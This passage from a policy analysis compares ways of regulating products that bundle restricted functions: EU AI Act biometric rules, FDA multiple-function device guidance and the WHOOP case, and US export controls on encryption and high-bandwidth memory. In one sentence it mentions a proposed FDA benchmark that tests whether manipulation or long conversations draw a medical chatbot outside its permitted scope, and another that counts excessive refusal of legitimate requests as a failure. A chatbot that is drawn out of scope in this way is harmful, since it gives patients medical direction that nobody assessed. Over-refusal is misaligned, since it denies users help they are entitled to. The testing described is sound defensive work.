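| Sorts footage by hair and eye colour | No, but possibly "biometric categorisation" | No template that could identify the person |
| Matches face, height, frame, hair or eye colour and gait against a database of known criminals | Yes | The combination singles out one person |
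| Border gate compares a face with the photo in the traveller's passport | No | It only verifies a claimed identity |
| The same gate also searches a criminal database | Yes | It now compares the traveller with other people |
| Stadium gate checks faces against a list of banned fans | No | Fans step up to the camera themselves |

The border gate is the clearest of these examples. Its classification changes when the software searches a database as well as checking the passport, even though the camera and the photograph stay the same. Bundling the search with the passport check does not exempt the search from the rules that apply to it. But a supplier could add the database search in an update, as BriefCam did with its face search, so an authority has to check what a gate does when it buys the gate and after each update.

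The stadium example is harder to defend. The software compares each fan with a list of banned people, as the hypothetical shop camera does. The Commission excludes it because fans must step in front of the camera to get in, whereas wall cameras in a metro station film people who take no part. A notice on the door does not count as active involvement, so the shop camera, which photographs people as they walk in, is probably still covered. If the shop made every visitor stop and face the camera, it would have a good argument that its system was no longer remote, even though it would identify banned customers just as surely. The remoteness requirement protects people from being identified without noticing, so a drafter who also wants to protect them from false matches should not rely on it alone.

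### Ancillary features

The Act deals with bundling more directly in its definition of biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to groups by their biometric data. Article 3(40) excludes a system that is "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". The European Commission explains recital 16 to mean that a feature is ancillary if, for objective technical reasons, it cannot be used without the main service, and if its integration is not a means of circumventing the Act. A filter that shows online shoppers how a pair of glasses would look on their face would probably qualify, because it has no use apart from the shop.

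Together, the conditions seem to require that the feature be useless without the service and that the service need the feature. Suppose the store management suite analysed how shoppers walk, inferred which of them had health problems and told staff to bring them a chair. The suite can count stock and measure queues without this feature, so the feature is not strictly necessary and the supplier cannot use the exemption. If the Act had required only that the feature could not work on its own, the supplier could have removed the feature's separate menu and claimed that it depended on the suite.

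The reference to circumvention matters less than it might seem. It appears in a recital, which helps to interpret the Act but is not an operative rule, and it could draw a regulator into a dispute about motive. The two technical conditions will usually settle whether the exemption applies before motive becomes relevant. The exemption is also narrow. It applies to categorisation, so a seller cannot use it to excuse face identification inside a suite, and it requires a commercial service, so it does not cover police investigations.

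### Classifying Track

If Veritone sold Track to police in the EU, the tool's classification under the draft would depend on how it works internally and which functions Veritone intends police to use. A search by clothing alone is outside the biometric rules. A search by build and hair is probably biometric categorisation, but not the high-risk kind. The classification is unclear when Track follows one person from camera to camera.

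Clothes and accessories are not biometric data, but the draft's examples conflict on bodily features. The European Commission treats a search based on height or on hair and eye colour as relying on biometric data, but says that tracking by "clothing colour and body outline" does not rely on such data. One way to reconcile the examples is to distinguish software that measures the body from software that only uses its shape to follow a moving figure. Veritone's statement that Track uses no biometric data does not settle the question, because the Act's definition is broader than the American usage that Wessler describes.

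Track also meets the condition of remoteness, since the people in the footage do nothing to take part. It can count as identification without giving names, because in the Commission's view identification need not establish a person's civil identity. Tracking a suspect counts if it relies on biometric data and compares them with a reference database. Veritone emphasized the lack of names when it launched the product in 2022 as Veritone Tracker, saying that the tool used "similarity detection" and no biometric identification.

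The remaining part of the definition is the reference database. An officer who enters "tall woman, dark hair, green coat" is filtering footage by description. The Commission says this is not identification, because the software creates no template that could identify the woman. But the officer may instead select a woman in one clip and search for her in other footage. The Commission says a template made from a single picture of a suspect could be a reference database, so this search could count as identification if Track's stored description of her body is distinctive enough to identify her.

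There is some evidence that Track stores more detail about people than users can search for. A Veritone spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users cannot search for it. That does not prove that the stored description is unique to one person. A market surveillance authority could test this by filming volunteers on two days in different clothes. If Track still linked the same people, it would be relying on their bodies. If it lost them, it would be relying mostly on their clothes, which is closer to following a red scarf.

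The source of the footage also matters. The Commission excludes software that compares people, and even faces, within material directly linked to a crime scene, because investigators are only working out what happened and do not match anyone against an outside database. This exclusion would cover Track when police load footage from cameras around a robbery, but the case for excluding it is weaker once they add YouTube videos and doorbell recordings from across a city.

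If Track does not identify people, it may still categorise them. The high-risk entry for categorisation covers only systems that infer sensitive characteristics, such as ethnic origin or health, from biometric data. Hair colour, height, age and gender are not among them. Skin tone comes closer to being covered, but software that uses it only to tell two people apart does not necessarily infer anyone's ethnic origin.

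The Commission's draft is weakest on clothing, because it excludes categorisation by clothes and accessories, such as scarves, hats and crosses, from the biometric rules. An officer could therefore search a demonstration for everyone wearing a cross or a headscarf without the software counting as a biometric categorisation system, even though the search would sort people by apparent religion. 404 Media found searches for signs of political affiliation, which suggests that this use is realistic. Track could still be high-risk under the Act's separate entry for software that police use to profile people during an investigation. EU data protection law defines profiling to include analysing a person's location or movements, which fairly describes a timeline of sightings.

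To cover Track clearly, a drafter could define the function as using automated image analysis to follow a particular person across places or times, whatever features the software uses. That definition would also cover a search for a lost child in a red coat, so the duties would have to be light enough for ordinary cases or begin only after a set time or number of cameras. Wessler's example favours a time threshold, because a coat identifies someone far better over a winter than over ten minutes.

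France already has a rule of this sort. The CNIL considers that programs which search recorded video by description can fall under the country's rules on software for matching evidence in criminal investigations, even when they do not compare faces. Only judicial police may then use them, and a magistrate must authorise each case. The rules were worded broadly enough to cover video analysis software, but the interior ministry did not apply them to it until January 2023. The national police filed their declaration of compliance in December 2023, eight years after they began using BriefCam, and the CNIL thinks investigators had probably often worked without the magistrate's approval.

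## A regulated function inside a larger product: the medical device method

BriefCam's software, with its face search, and San Francisco's office phones each combine a restricted function with many harmless ones. A rule that applies to whole products will be either too strict or too lenient for them. Since 2016, American medical device law has instead applied its rules to each software function separately. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, has published detailed guidance on how to do this.

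### Section 520(o)

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or functions of the body. In 2016 Congress added section 520(o), which excludes five kinds of software from that definition. *Multiple Function Device Products* (Fulmer, 2020), a presentation for the FDA, lists them as administrative support, general wellness, electronic patient records, clinical decision support, and the transfer, storage and display of data.

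Section 520(o)(2) covers products that combine a device function with a non-device software function. The FDA may not regulate the non-device function as a device, but it may consider how that function affects the device function when assessing whether the device function is safe and effective.

Suppose a clinic's app books appointments and also analyses heart recordings for irregular rhythms. The FDA would review the heart analysis but not the booking system, unless the booking system could affect the analysis, for example by delaying it or mixing up two patients' recordings. Adding a booking system therefore doesn't let the developer avoid review. The FDA also cannot use the heart analysis as a reason to regulate the booking system. This limit matters because a developer who feared that one medical feature would put the whole app under review might leave that feature out.

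According to Fulmer, the FDA can bring excluded software back under regulation if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, though the agency must also meet other conditions.

### The steps in the FDA's guidance

FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) sets out a procedure for applying the statute. The guidance, which is final but not binding, also extends the approach from software to hardware. When the FDA reviews a stomach balloon, for example, it may check how a guidewire in the same product affects the balloon, even though the guidewire needs no review of its own.

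The developer first lists the product's functions. The guidance defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product". Software that its maker intends only for analysing data has one function, while software intended for storing, transferring and analysing data has three. It does not matter which of the three is most important, so bundling does not help a company as it would under a test based on the product's main function.

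Next, the developer sorts the list into device functions that need review and what the guidance calls "other functions". The second group includes functions that are not devices, devices exempt from review before sale, and devices for which the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce the rules. If a company seeks clearance for software that analyses data and also shows trends, and the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules on trends, the agency reviews only the analysis, and its clearance covers only that function.

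The developer should also keep the device function as separate as possible in the design, for instance by giving it its own code and data, because this makes it easier to review alone. If the functions can't be separated, the developer should explain how they depend on each other and should control the resulting risks.

The developer then asks whether any other function affects the safety or effectiveness of the device function. The guidance suggests checking whether the other function supplies data for a critical calculation, and whether the two share code, memory, a processor or a screen. Connected functions do not always affect each other, since two programs may run on one phone without interfering with each other.

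If there is an effect, the developer asks whether it could add a risk or make the device function perform worse. The developer must include any potentially harmful effects in its application to the FDA, but includes helpful effects only if it wants to claim them in the product's labelling. It must assess and document all effects, or document that it found none, and inspectors can ask to see the records.

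When the company later changes one of the other functions, it repeats the assessment. A change that could significantly affect the device function, such as a new booking system that slowed the heart analysis, may require a new application. But if an update added another medical function, much as BriefCam's update added face recognition, the company would have to sort the new function from the beginning.

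The company must also report a serious injury or death if the information reasonably suggests that the device may have caused it, even if the company is unsure whether the device function or another function was responsible. Otherwise a company could blame the unregulated part of its product whenever the cause was unclear.

### A test for brain injury

One example in the guidance's appendix is a product that diagnoses recent traumatic brain injuries. It uses special hardware to record the electrical activity of the user's brain and has the user fill in an electronic questionnaire. An algorithm then bases the diagnosis on both.

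The device functions are recording the brain signals, analysing them to diagnose an injury, and presenting the result. The other functions are the general-purpose computer and the questionnaire. The algorithm depends on the questionnaire answers, so the questionnaire affects the diagnosis even though it may look like paperwork on its own.

The questionnaire or the computer could harm the diagnosis if a confused patient enters a wrong answer, the questions gather too little information, or the computer is too slow. The company therefore has to show that it has limited wrong entries and that the algorithm can detect inaccurate ones. It also has to test the product on ordinary computers, including their screen sizes. The FDA evaluates how the questionnaire and the computer affect the accuracy and safety of the diagnosis, but it does not evaluate either in its own right, so the company need not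 test the computer's electrical safety.

A design choice leads to a different result in another appendix example. A cosmetic device delivers energy to the body, and an optional app uploads treatment records for a physician to read later. Because the app cannot transmit anything while the device is delivering energy, the FDA treats it as having no effect on the treatment. The company records that finding in its own files and sends the FDA no documents about the app.

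The brain injury product would be harder to assess if the company replaced the questionnaire with a chatbot. If the chatbot only asked the same fixed questions, the old analysis would mostly still apply. But if it chose its own follow-up questions, decided that a headache was unimportant and told the patient not to worry, it would be doing part of the diagnosis, and the company could no longer list it as only a way of collecting answers.

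The procedure also covers only the other function's effect on the device function, not the harm the other function could do with the device's output. In 2024 the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors that analyses users' data and gives them personalised wellness recommendations. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom said the feature did not need a submission to the FDA before release. Such a feature could give bad advice even when the glucose reading is accurate. If the advice feature is not a device, section 520(o)(2) lets the FDA assess whether it interferes with the sensor, but not whether the advice is good.

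A product that the FDA has cleared may therefore contain functions that the agency never assessed. The FDA says it intends to make this clear in the public summary of its decision, but someone who uses the reading and the recommendation in the same app is unlikely to look there. A drafter who copies the method should require the notice to appear beside the unassessed function.

### WHOOP and the boundary of wellness

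The 2020 guidance does not explain which functions count as devices, although every later step depends on that classification. Section 520(o)(1)(B) excludes software from the device definition if its maker intends it to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. Heart rate, sleep and blood pressure matter to both athletes and patients, so a company has some freedom to choose which group to address.

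WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, used that freedom with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP presented the feature as a way for users to understand their performance and well-being. In meetings and a letter in May and June 2025, WHOOP told the FDA that the feature was not a device and that the wellness exclusion covered it.

The FDA disagreed in a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), reasoning that an estimate of blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever its seller says. US rules let the agency infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances of its distribution, as well as the company's statements. The FDA pointed to a gauge that used green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range. It had also cleared other blood pressure monitors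 whose labels never mentioned diagnosis. WHOOP's disclaimers did not change the conclusion, and the FDA had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

The letter also raises a practical concern. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with high blood pressure, which often causes no symptoms. A doctor who then measured a high value might put it down to nerves and delay treatment.

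The FDA applied its rules only to the WHOOP band's blood pressure feature. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that August that WHOOP had refused to withdraw the feature. On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued a new wellness policy that departed from the position in its warning letter, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026).

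FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) allows a non-invasive product to estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation solely for wellness. The product must not replace an authorised device or guide medical treatment. If its values resemble those doctors use, the company must have validated them. The two documents treat the main features of WHOOP's product quite differently.

| Blood Pressure Insights in 2025 | Warning letter, July 2025 | Wellness guidance, January 2026 |
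|---|---|---|
| Estimates the user's blood pressure | Makes it a device | Acceptable for wellness if it meets the other conditions |
| Gives a daily range and midpoint instead of a live reading | Makes no difference | Ranges and trends are acceptable |
| Uses colours to indicate a target range | Supports treating it as a device | Unclear, since ranges are acceptable but diagnostic thresholds are not |
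| Relates blood pressure to sleep | Counts against the wellness exclusion | Acceptable as context |
| WHOOP's website lists it among "medical-grade" insights | Quoted in the letter | Takes the product outside the policy |

The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2026) cites the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling. It does not describe the changes, so it is hard to tell how much each side conceded. It states that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for the modified feature, but it does not declare that the feature is not a device.

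Under the new policy, much depends on how a company describes its product. A company that drops the phrase "medical-grade" and never mentions hypertension can keep the measurement, and a user with high blood pressure will see the same number. Cedar, the invented company, similarly stays outside the AI Act's high-risk category by describing its assistant carefully. The requirement to validate clinical-looking values demands more than careful wording, but a manufacturer can meet it with its own tests, and the FDA does not plan to examine low-risk wellness products.

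The guidance also keeps an argument that the FDA used against WHOOP. To decide whether a product is low-risk, a company should still consider whether the FDA actively regulates products of the same type. The FDA does regulate blood pressure monitors, and the guidance lists them among the products that are not for wellness. WHOOP's feature now differs from such a monitor mainly in its stated purpose.

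The FDA moved this boundary without a change in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency issued the wellness guidance and a companion guidance on decision support without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for revisions that were more than minor. A legislature that wants a more stable boundary should put the main sorting criteria in the law, or at least require consultation before an agency changes them, though either step would also make mistakes slower to correct.

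### Software that advises doctors

The exclusion for clinical decision support, section 520(o)(1)(E), depends partly on who receives the advice. It covers certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. It does not cover software that analyses medical images or software that gives the same recommendation to a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

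The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift.

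The independent review condition makes sense for a program that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can look up the guideline and check the patient's values against it. It is harder to apply to a language model. A doctor can judge whether the model's stated reasons are medically sound, but they may not be the reasons that produced the recommendation. Anyone drafting a similar exemption should specify whether a plausible justification is enough or whether the user must be able to trace the recommendation to its actual basis.

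### Chatbots that answer health questions

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the FDA's oversight. The agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by then, but a US health department spokesperson said none was a generative AI device. When OpenAI unveiled ChatGPT Health in January, McCarty (2026) suggested in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that professional use of the product could bring the company under the FDA's jurisdiction.

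The exclusions in section 520(o) do not really explain why general chatbots are outside device regulation. Someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot is usually a patient, so the exclusion for advice to professionals does not apply. The wellness policy also fits poorly, because it rules out products whose functions refer to specific diseases, and chatbots name diseases readily. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* mentions wellness chatbots among the products whose rules had become less clear, and describes the 2026 update as only a partial response.

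The better explanation is intended use. The maker of a general chatbot offers it for writing, programming and many other tasks, but not necessarily for diagnosis. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act would count such a broad offer against the provider. American practice currently counts it in the provider's favor, so a chatbot can give much the same answer as a regulated device without counting as one.

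The reasoning in the WHOOP letter could support a stricter approach. If a blood pressure estimate is inherently associated with diagnosis, a chatbot answer that names the user's probable disease is even more so, and a disclaimer would not remove the association. But WHOOP had built a feature to produce one particular measurement, while the maker of a general chatbot can argue that medical answers are a by-product of a program that responds to almost anything. That argument is weaker if the maker has trained the model specifically on medical questions or advertises how well it answers them. It is weaker still if the product has "Health" in its name, because the maker has then identified the function.

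In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments, due by 19 October, on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no policy and does not address whether the ideas in it would need new legal powers.

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper also does not explain which features make a product a device, though it acknowledges that some or all health uses of generative AI may lie outside the focus of the agency's device oversight. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, quotes the principle behind the FDA's paper, that the agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

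For products that do count as devices, the FDA is considering rating risk by both how far the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics reports that advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash would rank low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain would rank high, even though the software only provides information in both cases.

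Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a chatbot may begin a conversation by giving information and gradually move to telling the patient what to do. The scale responds to this problem, which is also why the FDA is considering assessing whole conversations that patients might realistically have. The agency is also considering whether the words "talk to your doctor" make an answer any less directive. Crowell & Moring advise companies that have classified their generative AI tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction to review that classification.

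Many companies are avoiding products that the FDA might regulate. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in the field are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work, and that nobody wants to be the guinea pig. Some of this may be arbitrage, but a company that builds an administrative tool because it cannot tell what the FDA would require of a diagnostic one is mostly responding to uncertainty.

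### When the functions share one model

The FDA's procedure works best when a developer can identify each function and test it alone. The brain injury product meets this condition fairly well. A tester can feed wrong questionnaire answers into the algorithm and measure how often the diagnosis changes. Engineers can replace the questionnaire without changing the algorithm.

A general language model can't be divided into functions this way. The same parameters produce a recipe, a poem and an opinion on a rash, and the user types all three requests into the same box. Its developer could list one function, answering questions, or thousands, but neither list would help the FDA decide what to review. The step for later changes is also much harder to apply, because retraining the model to write better poems could alter its medical answers. Every update might therefore require a new assessment.

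The model could be treated as a computing platform, like a smartphone. The FDA does not regulate smartphones, but it assesses how a phone affects a medical app that runs on it. A skin cancer app in the guidance's appendix depends on the phone's camera, and the developer must show that the camera takes adequate pictures. In a 2024 paper for its advisory committee, the FDA noted that devices using generative AI may query models that are not medical devices themselves. The August discussion paper likewise focuses on the finished device as its maker configures it, not on the underlying model alone.

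The comparison has limits. The phone supplies a photograph and processing power, but the app's algorithm recognises the cancer. In an app built on a language model, the model may supply the medical judgement, while the app adds little more than written instructions and a screen. Testing the finished app still makes sense because its instructions and safeguards can change the answers considerably. But when someone asks a general chatbot the same question directly, there is no separate medical app to test.

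The app's developer may not control the model either. If another company updates it, the app's answers may change without any action by the developer. Covington reports that the FDA has asked which contracts and technical controls would help device makers detect such updates. The FDA has also proposed voluntary files in which model developers could give the agency confidential information for device makers to rely on. Innolitics notes that the paper acknowledges model developers' limited incentive to disclose this information.

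The FDA is considering tests of whether a product keeps to its purpose, for cases where the developer cannot separate its functions in the code. One proposed benchmark would test whether manipulation or a long conversation can draw a medical chatbot outside its permitted scope. Innolitics reports that refusing too many legitimate requests would also count as a failure. Such tests are useful, but they provide a different kind of assurance from a partition in the software, because a chatbot that stayed within its scope in 10,000 test conversations may still leave it in the next one. With a partition, the booking system cannot alter the heart recordings because it has no access to them.

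The FDA acknowledges that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test. It proposes to assess competence roughly the way doctors are assessed, with examinations before practice and supervision afterwards, and asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring later. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the agency has been reluctant to make that trade in practice. She also doubts whether the new terms will make things clearer when companies build generative AI into products with several functions. She thinks the FDA's paper skips an earlier problem, which is how a developer should specify what a device with such varied outputs has to do.

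UpDoc, whose software follows up with patients between visits, shows how a developer can restore some separation. Innolitics describes the product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a deterministic protocol inside a conversational layer. A reviewer can test the protocol like ordinary medical software and then check whether the conversational layer passes information to and from it correctly. The clearance seems to conflict with the health department's statement that the FDA had authorised no generative AI device, but the department may not count a device that puts a language model around a fixed protocol.

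A drafter could build on this design. If a provider separates the regulated function, the regulator would review that function and its connections to the rest of the product. Otherwise, the regulator would test how well the whole product performs that function, and repeat the test after any update that could change the result. The provider could still offer poems and recipes from the same model without review, but could not cite them as a reason to avoid testing the model's medical answers.

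Separation would create another risk in a general chatbot, because something has to recognise which messages belong with the medical component. "I have chest pain" is easy to recognise. But a user who asks for a gentler exercise plan because climbing the stairs has started to hurt may need the same advice, and the chatbot might treat the message as a fitness request. A regulator would therefore have to test both how reliably the chatbot passes on such messages and how well the medical component answers them.

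## Parts, packages and thresholds: what export controls show

The FDA can ask a developer how a product's functions affect one another, and ask again after an update. Export officials usually have to decide before a shipment leaves, because a chip is hard to recall once it is abroad. For decades they have dealt with ordinary machines that contain controlled parts, and with ordinary-looking parts that can be combined into a controlled machine. In the United States, most of the rules on such exports come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. The list mostly describes items by their technical properties. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed item to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses.

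### Encryption inside ordinary products

BIS has long controlled products that use strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. As cars, tills and medical equipment began to encrypt their messages, the control came to cover many products of no strategic interest. In December 2009 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to exclude products that use encryption only to support their main function. BIS (2010) adopted the exclusion in June 2010 as Note 4 to Category 5 Part 2, the information security section of its control list.

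BIS has since moved Note 4 into the list entry, 5A002.a, and reworded it to state what the entry covers. BIS says the change did not affect the entry's scope. A product with strong encryption falls under the entry if its primary function is information security, or if it is a digital communications or networking system, a computer, or a product that mainly stores or processes information.

BIS's *5A002 a.1-a.5* defines a product's primary function as its "obvious or main purpose", or the function that is not there to support other functions. A vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda is outside the entry, because the message only helps it sell drinks. BIS also gives pairs of similar products where the entry covers one but not the other.

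| Inside the entry | Outside it, or possibly outside |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose laptop | A child's laptop that connects securely to a single literacy site |
| A Wi-Fi chip for mobile phones | A chip that lets a utility meter talk only to specific meter readers |
| A messaging app | A garage's app for discussing a car repair with the mechanic |

This main-function test is harder than most to avoid by adding functions, because the functions it lists are broad. If the maker of the literacy laptop kept adding features, it would end up with a general-purpose computer, which the entry covers. Being general-purpose counts against the exporter here, but it currently helps the maker of a general chatbot under American medical device law.

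An exporter could still put a controlled encryption device inside a machine with some other main purpose. Paragraph a.4 of the entry covers such a machine when the encryption supports a secondary function and the built-in device that performs the encryption would be controlled if sold alone. BIS gives the example of an exercise bike with a web browser. The entry does not cover the bike because the browser, sold alone, would qualify for an exemption. It would cover a bike that had a controlled encryption module instead of the browser.

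The Export Law Blog doubts that the paragraph has much effect, because its coverage is unclear and its predecessor hardly ever seemed to apply. That may be right, but a backstop that rarely applies puts little burden on honest exporters.

A manufacturer could also ship a product without encryption but with an "open cryptographic interface", which the export regulations define as a mechanism designed to let a customer or someone else insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. BIS lists cryptographic interfaces among its examples of information security products, so an exporter cannot escape the entry just by leaving the customer to add the encryption. Similarly, BIS says that an exemption for connected industrial devices requires that users cannot easily change the encryption.

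The regulations also cover encryption that is present but switched off, unless turning it on requires a secure mechanism that the manufacturer controls. A comparable rule for face recognition would have covered BriefCam's 2022 update.

### Counting American content

When a foreign company builds American parts into its own product, BIS uses a minimum share of American content, known as the *de minimis* level, to decide whether the product falls under its controls. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the level at 25% of the product's value in most cases, and notes that in some cases any American content is enough. For a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran, the level is 10%. Only controlled content counts, meaning parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination.

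Suppose a foreign manufacturer sells a machine for $100,000 that contains $30,000 of controlled American parts. Those parts make up 30% of the price, so American rules apply. If the manufacturer adds $25,000 of locally made equipment and sells the larger machine for $125,000, the share falls to 24% and the rules no longer apply, even though the machine contains the same American parts.

BIS has responded by removing the minimum in some cases where a product cannot run without an American part, even if that part accounts for a tiny share of the product's price. Its December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) sets no minimum for certain chipmaking machines that contain American chips and are bound for China or other listed destinations.

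An aircraft maker that buys a finished flight recorder may be unable to tell which American parts are in it. Under BIS's second incorporation principle, the aircraft maker need not count them. Pillsbury's *Commerce Department Clarifies Second Incorporation Rule* quotes the limit on this principle. If the buyer helped design the recorder or chose its parts, BIS treats the recorder as a stage in building the aircraft, and the American parts count again. The buyer's influence over the design is a better test than the number of companies involved, because a company can add a supplier on paper but cannot easily give up control over a part it needs.

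### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside an AI processor so that data arrive fast enough to keep the processor busy. CSIS cites an estimate that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Before December 2024, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI processors to China but did not restrict most exports of HBM. Chinese designers could therefore import the stacks and package them with their own processors.

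The December 2024 rule controls the memory as a separate item. It applies to stacks with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2, which is the gigabytes a stack can move per second divided by its area in square millimetres. A stack of 100 square millimetres that moves 400 gigabytes a second scores 4, and so does a stack half that size that moves 200. BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have missed chips that used more, smaller stacks. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. The rule also applies to the South Korean producers Samsung and SK Hynix, because they make their memory with American equipment.

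The memory control excludes packages that contain both memory and a processor if their "dominant function" is processing. BIS reasoned that its separate processor controls, which apply to such packages depending on their performance, are sufficient. It foresaw one way of abusing the exclusion, so it kept memory restricted when the attached logic chip serves only as a control interface.

But the controls on processors do not measure memory. A package with plenty of fast memory and a weak processor can fall below the processing limits. If officials accept that processing is its dominant function, the memory control does not apply either. In explaining this exclusion, BIS does not say how to measure dominance.

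The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis alleges that companies took advantage of this. In April 2025, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) reported in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Samsung memory was reaching China in packages with cheap, simple processors. They said they thought the parts were deliberately attached so weakly that buyers could recover the memory. They described the shipments as "technically allowed". Their public evidence was a surge in one distributor's revenue after the controls began.

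SemiAnalysis judged by September that the shipments had stopped. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) base this on the distributor's revenue returning to normal and credit their own exposure of the practice, but they warn that other smuggling may continue. Revenue can show that sales rose and fell, but not what was in the packages. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) repeats the allegation with the word "reportedly" and relies on SemiAnalysis for the claim that the shipments ended, so it does not independently confirm either point.

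The shipments may not have been lawful either. The September account calls the attached chips "non-functional", and processing can hardly be the dominant function of a chip that does not work. BIS also says that, under a general provision, parts built into larger machines need no licence of their own, provided that they are normal components of the machine "or that the physical incorporation is not used as a device to evade" the licence requirement. The word "or" considerably weakens the condition against evasion because, read literally, it lets an exporter who builds in a normal component to evade the requirement rely on the first condition alone.

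AI Frontiers recommends warning chipmakers and packagers to watch for memory that a buyer could easily remove. A drafter could also replace "dominant function" with a ratio, so that a package remains subject to the memory control if it has far more memory bandwidth than its processor can use. An engineer could check that from the specifications without asking why anyone built the package.

Timing seems to have mattered more than packaging. SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, 7 million of which Samsung shipped in the month between the control's announcement and the deadline for full compliance. AI Frontiers therefore recommends giving as little notice as possible of future controls, even if this loses some allied support. BIS has moved in that direction, filing its most recent chip rule on 16 November 2026, three days before it took effect.

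### Counting the stacks

BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some older memory to go to China for packaging. It covers stacks with a density below 3.3, which CSIS takes to mean the HBM2 generation introduced in 2016. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country, the chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must send it straight to the packaging site, with no distributors involved.

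If the packaging company is American or from a listed partner country, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the exporter. The exporter then checks that the chips contain the same number of memory stacks as it sent, and sends the chips to the buyer.

An exporter that sends 80,000 memory stacks for a chip that uses four should receive 20,000 chips. If 19,900 come back, they contain 79,600 stacks, and the gap is 0.5%. If only 19,700 come back, the gap is 1.5%. Any gap above 1% is a "red flag", and the exporter must resolve it before delivering the chips or sending more memory to that designer or packager. If it cannot, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the gap. The tolerance presumably allows for units spoiled in packaging, but an exporter that sent a million stacks could leave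 9,000 unaccounted for without raising a red flag.

The count detects a packager that keeps some of the memory. It would not have detected the trade that SemiAnalysis described, because all of that memory was inside finished packages, so the numbers would have matched. To prevent that trade, the exception relies on its limits on the memory's performance and on who may buy it.

### Parts made for a controlled machine

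Unbundling raises the opposite problem, because an exporter could ship a controlled machine as a set of uncontrolled parts. Many entries on the control list therefore cover parts "specially designed" for a controlled item. The current definition of that term dates from the export control reform that BIS began implementing with *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013).

The definition works in two steps. The first is broad and covers, among other things, any part for use in or with a controlled item. The second releases parts that have ordinary uses elsewhere. These include screws, washers and similar hardware, as well as any part with the same function, performance, form and fit as one already used in an uncontrolled product. The second step can also release a part if records from the time of its development show that its maker intended it for both controlled and uncontrolled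 products.

A hypothetical supplier ships a valve, screws and a pump for a controlled etching machine. The valve is "specially designed" because the supplier developed it only for that machine. The screws are not, and neither is the pump, which the supplier already sells to dairies. An inspector can classify the parts from their history without seeing the assembled machine.

The same reasoning would help with the shop camera divided among several firms. A camera module built to turn faces into lists of numbers looks specially designed for identifying people, but a search service that mostly handles songs and product photographs does not, so its owner could carry on as before. The test is weak against a system built entirely from general parts, because the second step releases them all.

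BIS handles factories differently. It restricts supplies to individual facilities that make advanced chips, and it normally counts each building as one facility. A company could therefore keep its advanced production in one building and order equipment for ordinary production next door. Since December 2024, BIS has treated a physical connection that would let production run across both buildings as a red flag. It considers the two a single facility unless the exporter, which knows the most about the customer, can show that the building receiving the equipment makes no advanced chips.

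### Chip thresholds and the chips designed to fit them

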